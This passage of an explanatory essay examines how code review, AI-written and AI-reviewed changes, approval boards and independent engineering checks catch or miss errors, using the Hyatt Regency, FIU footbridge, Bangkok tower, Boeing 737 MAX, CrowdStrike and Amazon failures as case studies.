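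There is some evidence that review prevents failures. Shane McIntosh and colleagues (2014) compared parts of three open-source programs, allowing for differences such as size and how often programmers changed them. They estimated that parts whose changes often skipped review had up to two additional defects after release, and that parts whose changes were reviewed with little participation had up to five additional defects. The comparison can't rule out other explanations, since poorly understood code may both attract fewer reviewers and contain more defects. But it measures defects after release, unlike the counts of comments.

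### Reviews of AI-written code

Since 2025, coding agents have proposed changes under their own names, and researchers can follow what happens to them. Miku Watanabe and colleagues (2025) studied 567 changes that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 84% of them into the shared program, compared with 91% of similar changes by people. The projects made no further modifications to about 55% of the merged Claude Code changes.

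Acceptance does not measure the quality of a change, as two findings in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) show. In a study of 33,707 changes by agents, about 28% were accepted almost instantly. Unless somebody had read those changes before the agent submitted them, their acceptance shows only that nobody objected. In a companion study, 38% of the rejected changes failed because the reviewers had abandoned them, and many of those might have been good.

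Better evidence comes from tracking projects after their developers adopt an AI tool. Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had started using the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that had not. The Cursor projects produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded within a couple of months. Warnings from tools that search code for likely mistakes rose by about 30% and code complexity rose by about 40%, and both increases lasted. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the size of the effect today is uncertain.

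Larger and newer figures come from companies with something to sell. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in March 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to Osmani, the company compared periods of low and high AI use and found these changes:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Median time a review takes | Up 441.5%, or about 5.4 times as long |
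| Changes merged with no review | Up 31.3% |
| Incidents per merged change | Up 242.7%, or about 3.4 times as many |

The middle figure is a relative increase, so it is less dramatic than it may sound. If 10% of changes had no review before, about 13% would have none now, but the starting rate can't be worked out from the percentage. The rise in incidents is more worrying because it is adjusted for the larger number of changes. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. But Faros had no comparison group, and a team that begins using AI heavily may also be growing or taking on harder work.

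CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 open-source changes that had an AI co-author with 150 written only by people. The AI changes had about 1.7 times as many issues. CodeRabbit gains if customers think AI code needs more review, though this doesn't make the figure wrong.

Programmers in online discussions describe a different problem. A reviewer can ask a colleague what a change was for, but one developer said that reviewing an agent's work made them "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The checker of a large bridge can at least work from the approval in principle, while an agent's reviewer may have neither the reasoning behind a change nor a written statement of what it should do. Osmani thinks agents could easily record their reasoning, and suggests that reviewers refuse changes that come without a statement of purpose and evidence that someone ran the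 code.

### AI reviewers in daily use

AI models now do much of the reviewing too. GitHub says an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its site. Anthropic reported that its AI reviewer raised the share of its changes getting a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Before that, about five in six changes at a leading AI company had been getting at most a cursory review.

Osmani describes an experiment in which an engineer ran four AI reviewers on the same 146 real changes. The tools flagged 617 different places in the code. Of these, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool, and none were flagged by all four. Osmani concludes that different tools catch different bugs, so important changes should be reviewed by two.

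Overlap of this kind can also give a rough estimate of how much everyone missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in a program and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests a detection rate of about half. If 15 faults are about half of the total, there are about 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about 5 remain. The general formula is

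N ≈ ab / c,

where a and b are the numbers that each reviewer found, c is the number both found, and N is the estimated total.

The four tools' findings overlap very little, so c is small and N is very large. By this estimate, the tools may have missed far more faults than they found. But the formula assumes that every finding is a real fault and that all faults are equally easy to find. If the tools often raise minor points that the others reasonably leave out, their findings will overlap little anyway, and the estimate is far too high. If the tools all miss the same kinds of fault, the estimate is too low. To measure their AI reviewers' detection rate, teams have to follow the changes after release and count the faults that turn up.

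### What the DORA surveys asked

The most quoted evidence on who should approve a software change comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that Google now runs. In its surveys, people who make and run software report how often their team releases, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly the team recovers from a failure, and what share of its changes cause a failure that needs fixing. DORA calls this share the change fail rate.

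*Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, describes an early version of the approval question. Respondents chose which arrangement applied to their team: an outside body approved every change, an outside body approved only high-risk changes, colleagues reviewed one another's changes, or there was no approval process. Outside approval of every change was associated with slower releases and slower recovery, but not with the change fail rate. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

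DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in the 2019 survey, approval by a board or senior manager harmed delivery performance, and that DORA found no evidence of fewer failed changes where approval was more formal. Organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. Low performers could still be a minority of these organisations. For example, if 10% of organisations without such approval were low performers, 26% of those with it would be.

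This result follows partly from how DORA defines performance. The time a change takes to reach users includes any days spent waiting for a board's decision, so outside approval makes a team look slower almost by definition. The finding on failed changes is more informative, but it also has weaknesses.

Respondents to DORA's survey estimated their own failure rates by choosing from broad bands such as 0–15%. If an approval board halved a team's failure rate from 14% to 7%, the team would give the same answer before and after. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether the board or the failures came first. Companies with fragile old systems have good reason to set up a board, so a board that reduces failures could still appear alongside many of them. DORA says that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding more approvals.

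DORA thinks that boards make things worse by delaying changes until they pile up into large releases. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. A release of 50 changes then has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of containing at least one, and engineers must search all 50 changes to find it. If the team released the changes one at a time, it would still expect one fault among the 50, but would know at once which change contained it. The example also shows a problem with the failure rate as a measure, since a team that counts each release as one change will report 64% in the first case and 2% in the second, although the code is the same.

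DORA's 2025 report, based on answers from nearly 5,000 people, focused on AI. About 90% of them used it at work. Heavier use was associated with delivering more software, a reversal of the previous year's finding, but still with less stable releases. The report described AI as an amplifier that improves well-run organisations and worsens the problems of others. About 30% of respondents had little or no trust in the code that AI produced. These findings, too, are correlations in self-reported answers, though the link with less stable releases is consistent with Faros's records on failures.

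### An approval board is not an independent check

DORA's findings don't support some programmers' claim that a bridge-style check would waste time in software, because an approval board usually judges a change from a description, without reading the code or redoing the work. DORA's explanation for the result is that people so far from a change may not understand its implications.

The nearest equivalent in bridge work would be a technical approval authority that had to decide whether the calculations were right without a certificate from a checking firm. Nobody expects the authority to do this, because it is the checking firm's job. Abolishing the checking firm but keeping the authority would probably leave more calculation errors in finished designs, and a survey might well find that the authority's approval made no difference.

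DORA recommends replacing most board approvals with review by colleagues, backed by automated tests and monitoring. Colleagues can read the change, so their review is closer to a check than a board's approval is, although they still start from the author's work. Review by colleagues also keeps the rule that nobody approves their own change. DORA would still involve senior people in business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to release sooner.

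Hardly any software team has two people write the same change separately, so a survey of current practice can't show whether that would help. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs suggest that it would catch many faults but miss some in the parts that both developers find difficult. To measure the benefit, a company could choose some of its riskier changes at random, have a second developer or an unrelated AI model write each one separately from the same specification, and compare the two versions before release. It would then count the failures from these changes and from its other risky changes over the following months, and record the cost of doing the work twice.

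## Failures that passed the checks

Surveys and project records rarely show how a particular error got past a particular checker. Accident investigators can often find out, because they read the calculations, emails and contracts and question the people who signed them. But they can't tell how often checks fail, because they study only the cases that ended in an accident.

Suppose 50 bridge designs each contain a dangerous error, and independent checkers catch 45 of them. If the other five bridges fall, investigators who study only those five will find that the check failed every time, although it caught 90% of the errors. The cases below are also well known because something passed a check, so they show ways in which checks fail but not which way is most common.

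### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981 two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring more than 200. The hotel had been open for about a year. The fourth-floor walkway hung from the ceiling on steel rods, and the second-floor walkway hung directly below it. The rods passed through hollow steel beams under each walkway, and a nut beneath each beam held it up.

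In the original design, one long rod ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. The fabricator, Havens Steel, replaced it with two shorter rods, which were easier to make. The upper rod ended at the fourth-floor beam, and the lower one hung from that beam.

Let P be the load that each walkway puts on one hanger. With a single long rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam supports only the fourth-floor walkway, because the second-floor walkway hangs from the rod itself. The load on that nut is P. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the same nut has to support both walkways:

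P + P = 2P.

The rods carry the same load in both arrangements, 2P in the upper part and P in the lower, so an engineer who checked only the rods would have found nothing wrong.

The federal laboratory that investigated the collapse, now called NIST, found that the change had essentially doubled the load on the fourth-floor connections, and that the original connection was already inadequate. At full design load, the original connection would have carried about 90 kN. The city's code required it to resist about 150 kN, but it could resist only about 60% of that, or 90 kN, which left no margin. Using two rods raised the requirement to about 300 kN, so the connection had only 30% of the required strength. The walkways held a few dozen people that evening, far fewer than the code allowed for.

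Several checks could have caught this. The fabricator, Havens, sent its shop drawings, the detailed drawings of each part, to G.C.E. International, the engineering firm responsible for the structural design. G.C.E. stamped them in February 1979. This review is meant to catch departures from the design, and the drawings showed two rods where the design had one. But nobody at G.C.E. did calculations for the connection. G.C.E. expected Havens to design it, while Havens took the sketch in G.C.E.'s drawings for a finished design. The two firms later disagreed about whether G.C.E. had also approved the change by telephone.

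Part of the lobby roof fell during construction in October 1979. G.C.E. undertook to recheck the steel connections there but missed the walkways. It had also asked the owner to pay for a full-time site representative, and the owner refused. Even a careful site inspector might have passed the walkways, because the crew built what the stamped drawings showed.

### A footbridge in Florida

No separate firm redid the Hyatt calculations, but one did review the footbridge that Florida International University (FIU) was building over a busy road in Miami. The bridge's concrete main span was 174 feet (53 metres) long, which would have put it in category 3 in Britain. On 15 March 2018, five days after crews moved the span into position, it fell 18.5 feet onto eight cars, and six people died.

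The official account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had made errors at a joint near one end, where a sloping member and an upright met the deck. The load on this joint was almost double what FIGG had calculated, according to the trade publication Construction Dive, and FIGG had also overestimated the joint's strength. The error in the load alone would have used up most of a safety factor of 1.8.

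Florida's rules required an outside engineer to review the design throughout the stages of construction. Equipment World's *NTSB* reports that FIGG first gave the review to one of its own departments and only later hired another firm, Louis Berger, which the state had not prequalified for this work. FIGG had negotiated the fee down from $110,000 to $61,000, and Louis Berger didn't have the budget to evaluate the joints. It analysed the completed bridge but not the partly built bridge that would stand over traffic.

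The joint began to crack three weeks before the collapse. According to Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2019), the cracks spread and grew to 40 times the size engineers commonly accept. Two days before the collapse, FIGG's lead engineer left a voicemail for a state official, saying the cracks were not a safety problem. The official was away and heard it the day after the bridge fell.

On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's engineers told the project team much the same at a meeting. Workers then tightened the steel rods inside the sloping member, hoping to close the cracks, and the bridge collapsed. The tightening was a change to the design, so a professional engineer should have reviewed and sealed it, but nobody did.

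| Checkpoint | What it should have caught | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FIGG's own design work | An overloaded joint | FIGG put the load too low and the strength too high |
| Independent review | The same errors, by separate analysis | Louis Berger found neither |
| Construction inspection | Damage during the work | Inspectors recorded the cracks, but work went on |
| Review of the tightening | A repair that could break the joint | No independent engineer looked at it |
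| Power to stop work and close the road | Danger to the public | Nobody used it |

The NTSB named five organisations that should have stopped work and acted to close the road: the builder, the designer, the inspection firm, the university and the state transport department. The university later said that it had relied on professionals to tell it about safety concerns. It relied most on those at FIGG, the designer, whose mistaken calculations made the cracks look harmless. The construction magazine ENR quoted the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, as describing the "bridge screaming at everyone that it was failing".

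Florida already required a qualified and independent reviewer, so new rules alone would not have been enough. The state revised its peer-review requirements after the collapse. The NTSB also wanted state staff to monitor and inspect unusual bridges, and the Miami Herald's *After FIU bridge collapse, feds say FDOT needs to close roads* reports that the agency called on Florida to close roads when such cracks appear. Under that rule, a worried inspector can act without first convincing the designer that the cracks are dangerous.

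### The State Audit Office tower in Bangkok

On 28 March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar shook Bangkok, and the unfinished headquarters of Thailand's State Audit Office collapsed, killing at least 92 people. It was the only building in Thailand to collapse completely, according to ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted* (2026), an Associated Press report. Many other towers went through the same earthquake, so shaking alone is a poor explanation for the collapse.

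The project had engineers to sign the drawings and a group of three consulting firms, known as PKW, to supervise construction. The supervision contract was worth 74.65 million baht, about 3.5% of the construction price. The client, the government's audit office, handled the project through staff committees. Thai law generally exempts state agencies from the ordinary building permit, so the city had a smaller role than an American building department would.

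Four universities investigated with Thailand's professional engineering bodies and reported in June 2025. The Nation's *SAO releases one-year report on building collapse, cites four main causes* (2026) gives their findings:

- The collapse began on floors 1 to 4, where the walls around the lifts and stairs failed in shear, meaning that sideways forces tore them apart.
- Concrete samples from these walls were, on average, weaker than the standard required.
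- The drawings did not comply with the law in force, so the building could resist less force than it should have.
- The steel bars that tied the connecting beams to the walls did not run far enough into the concrete.

Different checks should have caught these defects. Site supervisors and concrete tests should find weak concrete. The third defect was in the design, whose details followed a 2008 American code and a 2009 Thai standard, although a 2018 version of the Thai standard applied. A checker who used the designer's list of standards could have redone every calculation and agreed with it. Under CG 300, the authority would review that list in the approval in principle. Thai PBS's *TikTok Clip Falsely Claims No One Was Held Responsible* quotes Amorn Pimarnmas, a member of the government's inquiry, as calling the findings preliminary.

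The project also went through nine revisions. Khaosod English's *Luxury Redesign Under Scrutiny in Fatal Bangkok Building Collapse* (2025) reports that only the fourth, which redesigned the lift core and the walls around it, was structurally significant. Fulcrum, a Singapore-based commentary site, reports that the changes thinned the core wall from 30 cm to 25 cm. If nothing else changed, that would reduce the concrete's contribution to the wall's shear strength by about a sixth. The universities' four findings do not include the thinner wall.

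A change to the core needs an engineer's approval, and it is uncertain who gave it. The engineer and senator Somkiat Chusaengsuk told police that someone had used his name in the amended lift-shaft design without his consent, according to Bangkok Post's *Senator's name 'illegally used' as collapsed State Audit Office project manager*. He said he had nothing to do with the project. Khaosod English's *17 Warrants Issued in Bangkok Fatal Building Collapse Case* (2025) reports that an 85-year-old engineer's signature was on the construction plans, although he had said in interviews that he did no design work. If these accounts are true, the documents named people as having checked a design they had never seen.

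Prosecutors have charged 23 people and companies with causing deaths by failing to follow proper standards in design, supervision and construction, and with forging documents. The prosecution planned 62 witness hearings, and the defence wants to call more than 180 witnesses. All 23 deny the charges and dispute the concrete tests, according to a July 2026 article on the Thai news site Posttoday. The two construction companies, Italian-Thai Development and China Railway No. 10, asked the court in the summer of 2026 to have new samples tested in Switzerland. The court had already refused one such request.

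The only convictions so far are in a separate case. On 18 November 2026 a Bangkok court found China Railway No. 10 (Thailand) and its director, Zhang Chuanling, guilty of using Thai shareholders to hide the company's foreign ownership. The court sentenced Zhang to three years in prison and released him on bail.

The anti-corruption commission is also investigating more than 70 people, including four senior executives of the audit office. On 27 November an audit office spokesman said the commission had asked for documents but had not notified staff of any charges, according to the Thai business news site bangkokbiznews. Prosecutors in the collapse case have called audit office staff as witnesses.

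### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the nose down after a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled in some conditions, and Boeing had added MCAS to make it fly like earlier 737s.

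MCAS did what its requirements described, but those requirements mistakenly let it act on data from a single sensor and act again each time the pilots corrected it. Checks that trace aircraft code to requirements and tests were therefore unlikely to find the mistake. Boeing's safety analysis, done before the software was written, was the check meant to catch it.

That analysis had treated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two classes below "catastrophic", on the assumption that pilots would react within a few seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. In one Boeing test, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020).

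Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful in 2016, late in development. The original version worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees each time. The new one also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees. Boeing kept the same hazard class.

The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees whom it had authorised to approve work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. FAA test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

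The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of them reported such pressure. They knew the aircraft better than any outside official could, which is the main argument for delegation. But the FAA could only supervise them on matters it knew about.

The pilots were the last safeguard, and most of them had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of the flight manual, and the FAA agreed.

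### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike sells attack-detection software that runs deep inside Windows, where a crash can stop the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent the software a small file of new detection rules. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks lost systems they depended on.

CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of rule, which listed 21 pieces of information, and the part of the program that collected them, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never needed to read it, but one of the new rules specified a value. When the program tried to read the missing 21st piece, it tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to access and crashed.

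| Check | Done for the July file? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the rule type, including a stress test in March | No, done earlier | Passed, because the test rules accepted any value in the 21st place |
| Automatic validation of the file | Yes | Passed, because the validator also expected 21 values |
| Loading the file on a real Windows machine | No | Would almost certainly have crashed it |
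| A test for reading past the last value | No such test in the program | Would have prevented the crash |
| Staged rollout | No | Would have limited the damage |

The validator and the rule's author relied on the same incorrect definition.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program itself in stages and let customers stay a version or two behind. It did neither with the rule files, which it treated as data, not as a new program. It sent them out often to protect customers quickly against new attacks, since an attacker can use the hours that a slow rollout takes.

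Even a short first stage would have revealed the fault, though, because the crashes were immediate. Sending the file to 1% of those machines first would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million, and a trial on the company's own Windows computers might have prevented any crashes among customers.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the computers that had already crashed kept crashing each time they started, so somebody had to fix them individually. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike then introduced staged rollouts for rule files, gave customers more control over when to accept them, and hired two outside firms to review its code and its quality process.

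### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

Several outages hit Amazon's shopping site in early March 2026. On 5 March, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The *Financial Times* then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI help. It cited an email from Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's systems (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*).

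Amazon denies that such a rule exists. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon also says the *Financial Times* corrected some of its first claims.

Documents seen by the press suggest more concern than Amazon's statement does. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a briefing named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. *Business Insider* described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important systems. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the reset requires two people to review a change and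 engineers to document it in an approval tool. Such rules would cover changes made with or without AI, so they could exist even if Amazon is right that it made no special rule for AI users.

The same documents, as NDTV reports them, attribute the 5 March outage to a change that someone released without the formal documentation and approval process, and put the loss at 6.3 million orders. This points to a weakness that a senior engineer's approval would not address, because the company had an approval process and its systems let someone bypass it.

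### How the errors got through

Many of these failures involved a change made after the main check. The fabricator altered the Hyatt's rods, a crew loaded the West Gate Bridge with concrete blocks, the Grenfell Tower team swapped the cladding panels, Boeing strengthened MCAS, and CrowdStrike sent a rule unlike those it had tested. CG 300 and the aircraft software rules require people to repeat the affected checks after a change, but somebody first has to recognise that the change matters. Boeing thought the stronger MCAS belonged in the same hazard class, and CrowdStrike didn't think of a rule file as a release.

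Rechecking late changes would not always have been enough. FIGG's errors were already in the design that Louis Berger reviewed, and the Hyatt's original connection was too weak before anyone changed it.

Some checks were too narrow. Louis Berger did not have the budget to examine the joints, and its assignment did not cover the half-built bridge. CrowdStrike's validator checked that a file matched its definition but not that the program could use it. A narrow check can do harm if people believe it is broad. Anyone on the Florida project who knew that an outside firm had certified the design had a reason, though a bad one, to doubt that the cracks were serious.

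Some of these problems were worse because the checkers depended on the people they were checking. FIGG chose and paid Louis Berger and bargained down its fee, and Boeing employed the people who approved its work for the FAA. A British category 3 check has part of this weakness, since the designer proposes the checker. Independence would not have solved every problem, though. G.C.E. had nothing to gain from approving a weak connection, and the FAA was legally independent but relied on Boeing for its information.

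A signature is useful only if someone has done the checking it implies. G.C.E. stamped the shop drawings although nobody had done the calculation that the stamp was supposed to certify. In Bangkok, if the allegations are true, the engineers whose names were signed had made no examination at all. A public authority that relies on certificates, as the British one does, would have trouble spotting either problem from the paperwork. It could phone the engineer to confirm a signature, but to discover a missing calculation it would have to ask for the calculations.

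A senior engineer's sign-off at a software company has a similar weakness. It is a check only if the engineer reads the change carefully. When the engineer has 40 approvals waiting, it may do little more than add a name to a log, because requiring the sign-off doesn't give the engineer time to do it properly.

### After the failures

Structural and aviation failures led to outside investigations. The software failures outside aviation mostly did not.

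| Case | Main investigation | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Hyatt Regency | Federal laboratory, now NIST | Missouri revoked two engineers' licences |
| Florida footbridge | NTSB | Federal authorities barred FIGG from federally funded work until 2029 |
| Bangkok tower | Government inquiry and four universities | A criminal trial and a corruption investigation, both continuing |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators; several American bodies | A 20-month grounding in the United States and a new law on certification |
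| CrowdStrike | The company itself; a hearing in Congress | Lawsuits and new company procedures |
| Amazon | The company itself | Reported temporary rules, partly disputed |

The Hyatt engineers lost their licences in 1986, after a Missouri judge found them grossly negligent. The judge rejected the argument that an engineer could leave the design of the connections to the fabricator. Programmers generally aren't licensed. In the Boeing case, prosecutors charged one former test pilot with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation.

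The US Congress changed the rules for aircraft certification in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before the MAX flew again, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the sensors show that the nose is too high.

CrowdStrike published a detailed account of its failure, including the tests it had not run, and other companies can learn from it. But CrowdStrike decided what to examine and publish. The NTSB can demand records from everyone involved in an accident and has no product to defend. No outside body had that role after Amazon's outages, so the public has only press reports of internal documents and Amazon's denial.
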